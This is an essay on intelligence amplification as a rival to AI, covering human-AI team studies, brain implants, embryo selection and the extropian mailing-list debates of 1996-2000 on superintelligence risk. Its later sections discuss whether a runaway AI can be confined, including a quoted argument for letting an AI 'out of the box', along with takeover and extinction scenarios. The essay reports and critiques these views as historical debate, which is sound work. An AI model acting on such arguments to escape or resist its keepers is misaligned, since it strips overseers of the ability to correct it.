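*SRG 4*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists writing, printing and digital text editing among the innovations that made human organisations smarter. The Internet, the largest IA project on Vinge's list, belongs in that series, and like the others it has made groups more capable without producing a superhuman intelligence. But Vinge may have been right about its importance for a reason he didn't give, which is that it contributed to AI. The text that millions of people put online became the main training material for language models.

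The remaining proposals involved biology. Artificial limbs had already given engineers a reason to connect nerves to silicon. Direct brain links with low data rates might follow, because people learn flexibly enough that the electrodes might not have to hit exactly the right neurons. Vinge thought even 100 bits per second would be very valuable to stroke victims who could otherwise only pick words from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but it would require a precise web of electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision works.

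Adding a fast connection on top of the brain's existing pathways looked much harder still. Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain was growing, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos. He expected no amplification in the early years, but thought such work might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". He later admitted that some of his suggestions, presumably including this one, were a little scary on their face.

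### Chess teams

Chess players tried one of Vinge's proposals, teams of humans and computers, almost exactly as he had described it. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each man consulted a computer during the games. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers on both sides they drew 3–3. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the player's strength.

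The teams' advantage did not last. In a large online event in 2014, they still did better than engines playing alone, but by 2017 lone engines were finishing first, and engines have become much stronger since. In correspondence chess, which allows computer help, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

This could happen without the humans getting any worse. Suppose a player catches nine out of ten of the engine's mistakes but also replaces one in a hundred of its good moves with a worse one. If the engine makes fifty mistakes in a thousand moves, the player corrects forty-five of them and spoils nine or ten good moves, which is a large improvement. If the engine makes only one mistake in a thousand moves, the player usually corrects it but still spoils about ten good moves, so the team plays worse than the engine would alone.

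### Human–AI teams in experiments

Few jobs are as tidy as chess, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched through 5,126 papers and kept 74. These reported 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

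g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores.

Across 370 such comparisons, the teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, so in that sense IA clearly works. But the teams scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, anyone who cared only about the result would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

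Teams of humans and AI did 0.46 better than either alone when the humans were stronger than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time when classifying pictures of birds, while people were right 81 per cent of the time and human-AI teams 90 per cent. The AI was also right 73 per cent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, but people were right only 55 per cent of the time and the teams 69 per cent. If the errors of human and machine were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 95 per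 cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews. The teams came close to that figure with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and about 85 per cent of the comparisons came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. In the few tasks where people created something, teams did 0.19 better than the best performer alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. It was reasonable to hope that teams would do better with generative AI.

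In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the newer experiments on generative AI, and in October they published results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone and so couldn't tell whether the person was contributing anything. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests that having a person check everything the AI does is a poor use of that person's time. That finding is exploratory, though, and results varied widely between experiments.

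*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which doctors barely benefited from access to an AI that was better at diagnosis than they were. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave doctors a set of diagnostic problems. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Such results don't settle the question of IA, for two reasons. First, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experimenters have given people too little chance to learn how to collaborate with the AI. An hour with an unfamiliar program is a poor test of what someone could do after years of using one. Second, the 2024 analysis excluded, by design, tasks that neither a human nor an AI could do alone. Vinge hoped that a combined mind could do exactly such tasks, and a study that requires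 a separate score for the human and the AI can't detect this. But his hope depends on people continuing to contribute as the machines improve, and the evidence suggests that they won't.

### Wires and embryos

A brain implant could in principle make the partnership much closer. So far, surgeons have mostly given implants to people with paralysis or other serious illnesses. In 2023 a Stanford team reported that a woman whose motor neurone disease had made her speech unintelligible could produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation. The software got about a quarter of the words wrong. The following year another team in California reduced the error rate to about 3 per cent with a different patient, at a slower pace. Neuralink, which first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, reported that its first user controlled a cursor at eight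 bits per second. By early 2026 it had about twenty users.

These are wonderful results for the patients, but they are still well short of the 100 bits per second that Vinge had in mind for stroke victims. He was right that the electrodes don't need to hit exactly the right neurons. He expected the brain to do the adapting, but machine learning has done much of it by finding patterns in whatever signals the electrodes pick up. Progress in this kind of IA therefore depends partly on AI.

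More bandwidth may not help a healthy person much. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that the hard part is making sense of them. Caltech researchers Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about ten bits per second, whether typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. If that is right, a faster connection would not remove this limit. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on their book's website, that screens already deliver information from the Internet into people's heads. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect with a person's existing beliefs and skills in the right way, and nobody yet knows how the brain stores those.

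Parents can already try another method, which is to choose among embryos after *in vitro* fertilisation. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and predicts its future intelligence from thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Carl Shulman and Bostrom worked out in 2014 how much this could achieve. Leaving out some refinements, the expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = i(n) × 7.5 × r,

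where 7.5 IQ points is the standard deviation of the relevant genetic differences between siblings. The factor *i(n)* is how far the best of *n* embryos exceeds the average, in standard deviations, and *r* is the accuracy of the genetic prediction, from 0 to 1. With perfect accuracy, the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points and the best of a hundred 18.8. Multiplying the embryos by ten adds only about seven points, because extreme values are rare. With an accuracy of 0.4, the best of ten would gain 4.6 points.

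Several companies sell such predictions. The *Guardian* reported in October 2024 that one of them, Heliospect Genomics, charged up to $50,000 to test a hundred embryos, and that its staff spoke of gaining more than six IQ points. Nobody can properly check such claims yet because the children are too young. Even if the claims are true, a gain of six points is less than the average difference between two siblings and won't make anyone superhuman.

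Repeated selection would be far more powerful. Shulman and Bostrom considered growing eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos' stem cells in the laboratory, combining them into new embryos and selecting again. They estimated that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten might add as much as 130 IQ points. Biologists have made working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice, but not yet in humans. The estimate also assumes that genetic effects measured in ordinary people keep adding up far beyond the observed range.

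### Keeping pace with AI

Samantha Atkins and Eugene Leitl argued over the speed of augmentation on the extropians' list in September 2000. Leitl had written that the only realistic ways to begin an AI were to evolve one or to scan an animal's brain. Atkins replied on 27 September that one could instead start with willing humans and augment them continuously, first with external equipment and later with implants. Atkins thought people would then stay involved throughout, and the result would be reasonably likely to care about humanity. J. R. Molloy was delighted with this idea and thought it explained why AI would want to be friendly, since "AIs are us."

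Leitl replied within half an hour that the method was slow and probably needed nanotechnology to make implants the body would tolerate. It was also ethically difficult and risky, since "neurosurgery is no peanuts". Joining nerve tissue to digital hardware, a very different kind of system, would require a thorough understanding of nerve tissue. He thought the method would work in principle, as long as nobody bred an AI in the meantime. But he expected computers powerful enough for that within twenty or thirty years, when augmentation would have made "scarcely any headway". He predicted that an AI would then improve itself so explosively that it would leave the "cyborg wannabees" behind along with everyone else.

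In a point-by-point reply, Atkins wrote that people were augmenting themselves bit by bit anyway, and that many expected office workers to be online more or less continuously by 2009. Atkins considered AI at least as technically demanding as augmentation. Atkins also doubted that humans were bright or cooperative enough to build an AI as they were, so they might have to become smarter first.

Atkins and Leitl were both partly right. Smartphones have borne out Atkins's prediction about office workers, but the implanted memory modules that Atkins expected in the same message have not arrived. People without brain implants have built very capable AI, which weakens the claim that they would need to become smarter first. Leitl's range of twenty to thirty years covers 2020 to 2030, and AI has advanced much further than implants in that time. He was wrong about the method, since developers trained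 their systems instead of breeding them, and the explosive self-improvement he took for granted has not yet been seen.

Leitl also thought that biological parts would slow a cyborg down. Atkins replied the next day that an augmented human could direct several autonomous agents running at full speed and contribute mainly by evaluating their work. This fairly describes how many programmers now use AI. Atkins meant it as the state of the art "until we get human-level AI". It might not last beyond that because, as the example of the chess teams suggests, evaluators are useful only while they can recognise the agents' mistakes.

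Yudkowsky agreed with Leitl in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He considered the extreme case of scanning a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then upgrading it. The computer would need far more computing power than the brain, because it would have to simulate every biological accident that affects the brain's processing. Researchers would have very detailed pictures of neural circuits to learn from for some years before a perfect scan became possible. And to upgrade the scanned mind, they would have to understand how intelligence works. At each stage, somebody could use the same hardware and knowledge to build an AI sooner.

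Yudkowsky compared amplifying human intelligence to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. He argued that building the 747 would be easier, since nobody could scale up the bird without understanding aerodynamics. The comparison works well for brain scanning, which was deliberately chosen as the hardest case, but less well for choosing embryos. Breeders made cows that give several times as much milk as their ancestors without any theory of how an udder works. Yudkowsky allowed for such exceptions, writing that he had no strong confidence that AI was easier than augmentation, and that he might change jobs if someone found a technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter.

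Bostrom was more favourable in *Superintelligence*. He thought biological enhancement was probably feasible and could produce people somewhat more intelligent than anyone now alive, but that machines could ultimately become much more intelligent still. He expected little from brain implants because they carry medical risks and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a device outside the body.

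In *No Third AI Way*, Hanson argues on economic grounds that it makes almost no difference whether artificial hardware sits in a distant data centre or in a chip inside someone's head. It matters much more whether ordinary brains remain better than the hardware at some important jobs. If they don't, factories can make more hardware very quickly, whereas people grow slowly and are fragile and expensive. On this view, a person with an implant is like a horse with an engine strapped to it, where the engine does the work and the horse still needs feeding. Yudkowsky and Soares use much the same image, writing that cyborg horses built with 1908 technology could not have competed with the Model T, even if someone had started on them twenty years earlier.

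### The sinister elite

Even if amplified people did reach superhuman intelligence first, Vinge was not sure the result would be safe. He had expected to find reassurance in IA, since it at least lets humans take part in what he called a kind of transcendence, but he was certain only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that IA for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Amplified humans would also keep their inherited aggression, although Vinge thought much of it was no longer necessary in a world where losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises.

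He was also not sure that including everyone would solve the problem. He wrote that an Internet that woke up along with all mankind could also be a nightmare, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which a group mind has absorbed the people of Earth. He therefore had no version of IA that he could call safe. But he did not conclude that IA was more dangerous than AI, and he explicitly declined to propose that AI research get less money.

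In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also warned that augmentation could cause insanity, and that the danger would grow the further a person went beyond the normal human range. He argued that evolution fitted each part of the brain to work within narrow limits, and that even a change in the balance of chemical messengers can cause serious mental illness. He asked how much damage an evil augmented human could do, and suggested that such a person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He cautioned against assuming that all machines are enemies and all biological minds are friends.

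The elite is probably the more serious worry for modest amplification. A person with an IQ of 180 has the same sort of motives as everyone else, and humanity has long experience with clever people who want power. Such a person also sleeps, ages, needs allies and can't make copies of themselves. Ordinary checks on power work on such people, if imperfectly. They would work much less well on a human mind running in a computer, which could copy itself and think at great speed. So IA has the greatest safety advantage when the amplification is slight, but slight amplification is also the least able to keep pace with AI.

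People with amplified intelligence could be dangerous without being malicious. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now works on amplification, addressed an objection he had heard from several people, that smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. He thinks amplification would reduce the risk on balance, but in a companion piece, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he listed every reason he could think of for the opposite view and asked readers for more.

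If cleverer researchers solved every problem twice as fast, AI and the means of controlling it would arrive in the same order as before, only sooner. Amplification makes the world safer in this respect only if it speeds up the work on control *more* than the work on AI. Bostrom argued that it would. Engineers can improve AI by trial and error, which takes more patience than brilliance, but they may get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. They would therefore have to rely on insight rather than experience, and greater intelligence would give them more of it. This seems to me the best argument anyone has made for IA as a safety measure, though it assumes that the clever people choose to work on control, and they may take better-paid work instead.

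### Amplification during a halt

Yudkowsky has since become an advocate of augmentation, which he discussed on the podcast The Trajectory in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. He still thinks AI would win a race, and he and Soares now want governments to stop the race first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that augmentation is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because even brilliant researchers would need years or decades to learn how to make a superintelligence safe.

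Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on how badly people judge their own ideas. Medieval alchemists were sure they were close to making gold, and scientists still cling to pet theories until the evidence overwhelms them. Such mistakes are usually survivable, but the two think a mistake with superintelligence would not be. People "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and expect a plan to work only when it would. They would also come "pre-aligned", with the same basic emotions and social motives as everyone else. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that smarter people might write better treaties, and that faster progress in medicine and science would give people less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI.

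Einstein and von Neumann are awkward examples. Einstein signed the 1939 letter that urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one. Von Neumann helped design the American bomb and reportedly favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Both men had normal human motives, including the fear that a rival would get there first, and Vinge's competition argument depends on that fear. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably worry about a power grab, but they think the problem is manageable if the candidates are visibly altruistic, the enhancement is slow and the institution around them has good incentives. Those conditions are sensible, though whoever runs the institution would be choosing the elite that Vinge's reviewer called sinister.

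Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls for many people seven standard deviations above the average in intelligence, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Only about 117 billion people have ever lived, so probably no one has ever reached it. Choosing the best of ten embryos once would gain less than one standard deviation even with perfect prediction, so his target would require much stronger reproductive technology, the approach he favours. He admits in *SFF's HSEE grant round* that this approach can benefit only future children and is harder to improve by repeated trials than ordinary engineering. Weaker methods that work on adults would be quicker, but he notes in an *FAQ* about them that it is hard to find good reason to think any given method raises general intelligence at all.

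The obvious objection is the delay. A child conceived with today's methods would be in their mid-twenties by about 2052, and might need several more years to master the subject. In the comments on the companion piece, Benson-Tilsen tells a reader who thinks superintelligence will clearly come first that he sees a substantial chance of there being enough time, and that implants or signalling molecules might in theory work much faster. In *New cause area* he says that even on fairly short timelines, having amplified people in forty years instead of fifty might cut the risk by about a percentage point. This is a very rough figure, and it depends on the chance that nobody has built a superintelligence by then.

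A halt would therefore have to last for decades, while a generation of unusually intelligent children grew up. Controls on AI chips alone probably could not delay AI for nearly that long, because better methods would keep reducing the hardware that a hidden project needed. Governments would have to restrain research as well as chips, through several changes of leadership in every major power.

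## How did the extropians respond to the warnings?

Many extropians hoped that Vinge was right about superintelligence, and some looked forward to becoming superintelligent themselves. When they examined his idea together in 1998, they argued mainly about how fast the change would come and barely discussed whether people would survive it. By the autumn of 2000, arguments about extinction, confinement and amplification were appearing on their email list within a few weeks of one another.

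### The symposium of 1998

Robin Hanson invited people from well outside the movement. His list of the thirty-four includes the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian and four people whose ideas Vinge had discussed in 1993: I. J. Good, Eric Drexler, Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. None of these six was among the thirteen who commented. The absence of Good and Drexler mattered most, because Good had made everything depend on the machine being docile and Drexler had proposed the safeguards that Vinge attacked.

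In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) told the list that, during two weeks of open discussion, Vinge and the commenters would receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line. Vinge had warned him that teaching might make his replies slow or brief. On 11 September, Hanson wrote that he had wanted Vinge to flesh out and defend his claims. Failing that, he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky, Vinge's most energetic defender, shared his expectations but very few of his fears. He answered that Vinge was busy, and that if somebody else supplied the analysis, "that counts too."

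The thirteen comments dealt with the warnings as follows.

| Commenter | Human extinction | Confinement or built-in rules | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Benford | No | No | No |
| Nick Bostrom | No, but mentions unintended values | No | Uploaded minds as a possible route |
| David Brin | Through weapons; machines might also replace people | No | No |
| Damien Broderick | No | No | As a benefit |
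| Alexander Chislenko | No | Only "safeguards" in general | As a source of progress |
| Robin Hanson | No | No | Uploaded minds as a source of growth |
| Peter McCluskey | No | No | No |
| Max More | No | No | As the likeliest route |
| Michael Nielsen | No, but asks whether AI would dominate | No | No |
| Mitchell Porter | No | No | As a process to model |
| Anders Sandberg | No | No | As a source of faster growth |
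| Damien Sullivan | In a comparison | No | No |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Rejects built-in rules | As a way to build AI |

Nobody discussed confining a superintelligence or recommended amplification as the safer route. Max More came closest to recommending amplification. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from joining people and machines more closely, and that a single advanced machine would make little difference beside "billions of augmented humans". But he was predicting gradual change, and he did not propose speeding up amplification to make the world safer.

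Several commenters touched on the danger but did not pursue it. Sullivan accepted that minds a thousand times faster than ours might "arise and swamp us all", and compared a person who stood still to a chimpanzee driven extinct by early humans, but his remedy was mostly better education. Benford thought a superhuman minority would have to protect itself from the "outraged humanity" it had left behind. Brin feared that weapons of mass destruction would doom everyone unless people became wiser, so he saw a singularity more as a rescue than a threat.

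Nielsen thought it far from certain that AI would seize control of everything that people care about controlling. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want power, giving the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Superintelligent machines might also occupy their own niche, as humans live alongside bacteria without competing for the same things. Vinge found the comparison interesting, but replied that even if the best superhumans moved elsewhere, there might be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains". Bacteria are also an unusually comforting comparison, because they are tiny, very numerous and almost impossible to remove, whereas people need land, energy and a stable climate.

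Sandberg thought superintelligence was unlikely to be a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power. The owner would have to be too far ahead to be stopped, detect every rival project, and be willing to use the technology even against desperate opponents. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. This is a good argument about states, but it depends on the superintelligence having an owner, and Vinge had warned that it would not be anyone's tool.

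Vinge had to raise the danger himself. Brin had listed a singularity and self-destruction as separate possible futures, and Vinge replied that a singularity did not rule out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". In the same replies, he called a slow transition safer and described an arms race that might end in extinction. Hanson later put fifteen messages from the open discussion on his website, and none of them discusses either point. Finney wrote that rapid change might tear society apart, and the others mostly discussed growth rates, understanding and what the word "singularity" meant.

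The standard reprint, in *The Transhumanist Reader*, contains even less about extinction. It includes eight of the thirteen comments and omits those by Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. The omitted comments include the only two that mention superior minds wiping out inferior ones.

### A surge instead of a singularity

The dispute about speed was partly an indirect answer to the warnings, because a sudden catastrophe is less likely if superintelligence has to work through ordinary institutions.

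More doubted two of Vinge's assumptions. The first was that superintelligence would follow quickly once AI reached the human level. He wrote that humans have always had human-level intelligence, yet their cognitive scientists have not made anyone much smarter. A very fast human-like mind would still have to run experiments, wait for results and cope with a limited imagination. He expected that great improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

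The second assumption was that everything would change within days or weeks of superintelligence arriving. In More's view, this would sound more plausible to a computer scientist than to an economist. To change the world, a superintelligence would need money, physical equipment and the cooperation of people and companies, and it would have to work largely at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity seemed to improve, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he acknowledged that he could be wrong.

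More's second argument is the better one, but it answers less of the warnings than it may seem to. A machine that needs money and partners can get both by being useful, and the people who help it need not know what they are helping it do. It also depends on them only until it has its own factories and power supplies. A surge would give people more time, but they would still have to use it well. More has kept to his view, and he returned to the subject in *Extropic Thoughts* in 2025 with the essays "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity".

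Yudkowsky (1998) thought More's first doubt was the best objection anyone raised. He replied in *Singularity Analysis* that an AI with all the abilities of a human would already be well beyond human level, because it would also have the speed and precision of a computer. He imagined Kasparov pausing for a fraction of a second while a million chess moves ran through his head. Similarly, an AI might perceive code as directly as people perceive shapes, which would make it superb at programming its successor. Most current AI systems lack this advantage because they consist largely of trained numbers that nobody can read like code, although they do help write the software that trains later systems.

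Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement makes the disagreement precise. A more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent. Suppose each gain in intelligence leads to a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is less than 1, a first gain of one unit eventually produces a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

When *r* is 0.5, the total is 2 units, and when *r* is 0.9, it is 10. Improvement then stalls until people supply faster hardware or a new idea. When *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue until the AI reaches some physical limit. In effect, More expected *r* to be below 1 near the human level, and Yudkowsky expected it to be 1 or more. Yudkowsky conceded that humans all have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that minds tend to get stuck at that level, and he wrote several times that More could be right. But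 he thought a stall at the human level would last ten years at most.

Hanson doubted that greater intelligence would raise the economy's growth rate. He argued that if smarter workers make some things more cheaply, output jumps once and then grows at the same rate as before. For example, an economy growing at 3 per cent a year is about 4.4 times as large after fifty years. A 20 per cent jump at the start raises that to about 5.3 times, while doubling the growth rate to 6 per cent raises it to more than 18. Vinge's prediction requires something like the higher growth rate, but Hanson thought Vinge had argued only for a single jump.

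Hanson's evidence was that people had become more capable without progress accelerating. Average scores on intelligence tests rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Engineers used better and better computers to design chips, yet chips did not improve any faster, because they also became harder to design. Students and factory workers likewise make their easiest gains first.

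These examples show that *r* can be well below 1 when humans remain part of the process. They are weaker evidence about a process without humans, where better researchers could be copied as soon as they existed. Hanson accepted that growth rates had tended to rise as the world economy grew, but he saw this as a slow trend thousands of years old. On 18 September, he attacked a calculation of Yudkowsky's in which computers took over computer research and each doubling of speed took half as long as the last. He pointed out that humanity had tripled since 1930, but hardware had not begun doubling three times as often. Yudkowsky replied that day that the calculation was only an illustration. He wrote that he believed in the Singularity because "I, personally, think I can do it". He estimated that it would take him five years, given enough computing power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan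 Project.

### "The Powers will be ethical"

Yudkowsky had an answer to Vinge's warnings before the symposium. On 3 December 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky told the list that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off." Another member had accused him of worshipping the Singularity, and he wanted to show that he had reached this conclusion by reasoning. His argument went roughly like this:

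1. Minds act to achieve goals, and most goals serve some further goal. A person crosses the room for a tissue in order to stop an itch.
2. An intelligent mind checks whether its goals are justified. If there is already a tissue at hand, it has no reason to cross the room.
3. Human goals ultimately rest on others that evolution or upbringing supplied, and nothing justifies those.
4. A much more intelligent mind would question all its goals automatically. It would look for one that justified itself, which Yudkowsky called the Meaning of Life, and until it succeeded its goal would be to keep looking.
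5. Such a goal would be the same for every observer. If human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know this and act accordingly.

The conclusion depends on at least four conditions. A self-justifying goal has to exist, the Powers have to find it, it has to override the goals their makers gave them, and human lives have to have value under it. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent. Yudkowsky stated the third condition openly. He also wrote that if human lives had no meaning, he did not, "ethically speaking", care if the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. He thought they did have meaning and said this belief was "not all faith", but he had not published the rest of his reasons.

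The argument is weakest between its second and fourth steps. The person in the example gives up crossing the room because it no longer serves the goal of stopping the itch. A mind's highest goal has no further goal to be tested against, so the mind could notice that nothing justifies it and still have no reason to abandon it. Bostrom made the same point in the 1998 symposium, calling it a mistake to think that a mind would "revolt" and choose a worthy goal once it became intelligent enough.

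In his comment for the symposium, Yudkowsky said that his first allegiance was to the Singularity. He had T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date. He did not know whether the Singularity would improve humanity or take people apart for their atoms, but if it came down to "Us or Them", he would side with the superintelligences. He reasoned that they would be better than people at discovering what is good, so if they exterminated anyone, it would be for reasons the victims would accept if they were intelligent enough to understand them.

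By then he had given up the reassuring half of his 1996 claim. He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but he thought they might kill everyone. He also saw that this view assumed that "questions of morality are questions of truth." If morality depends on the observer, he wrote, "I could be suicidally wrong", although he thought immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He was unusually candid, but he was proposing to take that risk on behalf of billions of people who had not agreed to it.

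Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment, and said this should make him very careful in judging it. He observed that many successful ideologies had presented something as both good and inevitable, and that this was persuasive whether or not it was true. He was gently warning an admirer, and the warning also applied to some of his own writing.

Yudkowsky's comment did contain a safety proposal. He opposed giving an AI fixed goals such as "serve humans", because the machine might come to understand the words differently. He wanted its goals to rest entirely on reasoning, so that if the reasoning went wrong, the goals would collapse and the machine would stop. This would be an excellent safeguard if faulty reasoning reliably switched the machine off, but faulty reasoning can just as easily support a bad goal as no goal. Many people in history have reasoned their way to atrocities.

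*Singularity Analysis* was less confident about what the Powers would do. Yudkowsky admitted that he "hadn't the faintest idea" what "ethical" meant when he had called them that, and that the ultimate good might require turning humanity into spare atoms. He thought human survival depended on whether superintelligences would still need atoms, whether they would value humans and whether they would force people to upgrade. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead," but if they needed nothing, people would probably survive even if nobody valued them. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, but thought he did not need the answers because a superintelligence would know what was right.

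Yudkowsky still expected rational goals to prevail over arbitrary ones. An AI that keeps redesigning itself has to carry an arbitrary goal through every revision, whereas it can always work out a well-reasoned goal again. If each revision had a 1 per cent chance of losing the arbitrary goal, the goal would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five hundred revisions. But this treats the loss as an accident that the AI does nothing to prevent. An AI with a goal has a strong reason to give its successor the same goal, because otherwise the goal is less likely to be achieved. Yudkowsky thought it only "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences would end up with essentially arbitrary goals, the possibility that later became his main worry.

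Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge about confinement. On 13 December 1999, another member, Ken Clements, reported that he and others had found a way around every method they could think of for stopping a runaway AI. Yudkowsky replied that the problem looks worse the smarter you are. He thought a determined keeper might have a fair chance against a mildly superhuman AI but none against a Power. Vinge saw this as a reason to be afraid, but Yudkowsky wrote that "the correct thing to do is to let the AI out of the box", and that he would do so immediately because he was its friend.

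His conclusion follows from his premises. If a superintelligence is more likely than its keepers to know and do what is right, they gain nothing by holding it back. But this assumes that greater intelligence leads to better ethics. If the keepers release it and that assumption is wrong, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

A thread with this title ran on the list in September and October 2000. By then, Yudkowsky was signing his messages as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI. On 5 September, someone posting as Zero Powers suggested that a superintelligence would resent dealing with people's "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky answered that this was how an evolved human would feel, and that people cannot use their own intuitions about goals to predict a superintelligence.

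In 1998, he had treated arbitrary goals as barely possible. He now wrote that all ultimate goals seemed to be arbitrary "by default", and that a superintelligence should then do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do". The new argument offered little more assurance of safety, because a machine with an arbitrary goal would pursue that goal instead of doing what people asked.

Two days later, Yudkowsky gave a better answer. Jon Reeves had asked why an AI would want to be *unfriendly*, since killing or enslaving billions of people would take a lot of time and energy. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no such motive, but said the danger was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter and "use us for spare parts." Reeves also thought that intelligent beings value diversity, and Yudkowsky asked how that value would get into "an arbitrary piece of source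 code". He said an AI would have the goal of being friendly "because the programming team put it there."

This reversed Yudkowsky's 1996 argument that a superintelligence would discover ethics for itself and that programmers should not interfere. He now thought its friendliness depended on what they wrote. He had come to something close to Vinge's fear, but Vinge argued from how people treat animals, while Yudkowsky argued from where a program's goals come from. Yudkowsky's argument explains more because it shows both how a machine could destroy people without hostility and what its programmers would have to get right.

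On the same day, Eugene Leitl and J. R. Molloy had the fiercest argument in the thread. Molloy thought that having millions of AIs would keep AI safe, because some would serve as police, psychologists and even executioners for the rest. Only the best supervisors would get to reproduce. AIs that grew up in a free market would have to earn money and win favour with the right people. Molloy also argued that intelligent animals were usually cooperative, and that the best protection against a mad scientist was "thousands of responsible and reasonable scientists building millions of AIs".

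Leitl replied that among a thousand such scientists there would be at least ten lunatics, and that the sane ones would make mistakes. He expected a community of superintelligences to wipe out all biological life almost instantly, "as a side effect of them going about their business." He was less worried about nuclear and biological weapons, which could kill billions of people but not everyone. Like Vinge, he imagined a mind running a million times faster than ours.

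Molloy's plan requires that no AI get so far ahead that the others can't restrain it. Molloy suggested that all the AIs might improve themselves together, and Leitl answered that the chance of a billion of them taking off in the same minute was negligible. He was right, but Molloy needs only a few of them to be close behind the leader. If a takeoff lasts five minutes, as Leitl suggested it might, and a million AIs each begin theirs at a random moment in the same year, nine or ten others would begin during the leader's takeoff. If there were only a thousand AIs, the second would start about nine hours after the first, on average, which would be much too late to restrain it.

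So a very large population of AIs might prevent any one of them from taking over. But this would protect the AIs from each other, and Leitl feared mainly for the human bystanders. Two logging companies can compete fairly under strict rules and still cut down the whole forest. People would be safe only if enough of the AIs wanted to protect them or needed them as customers, and Molloy took for granted that the AIs would need human customers.

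Leitl illustrated confinement with a story about a prisoner who works in a salt mine and escapes if he touches a single grain of salt. His jailers could keep him away from salt, but then he couldn't work, and they would have no reason to keep someone so dangerous and useless. This is close to Fabulich's later point about the space heater. Leitl also thought that any really intelligent AI that dealt with people was only a step or two from being free. He had no plan of his own. He suggested that people might prevent extinction by changing the conditions in which AI developed, but in the same message he wrote that humanity as a whole apparently couldn't do anything about it.

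On 2 October, Leitl returned to the subject in an argument with Yudkowsky about whether a superintelligence would split into many competing kinds. Yudkowsky could see no goal of the superintelligence that splitting would serve. Leitl answered that it didn't need to be anybody's goal, because natural selection begins wherever things copy themselves imperfectly and resources are limited. He argued that the copies that spread best would become common, whatever their designers wanted.

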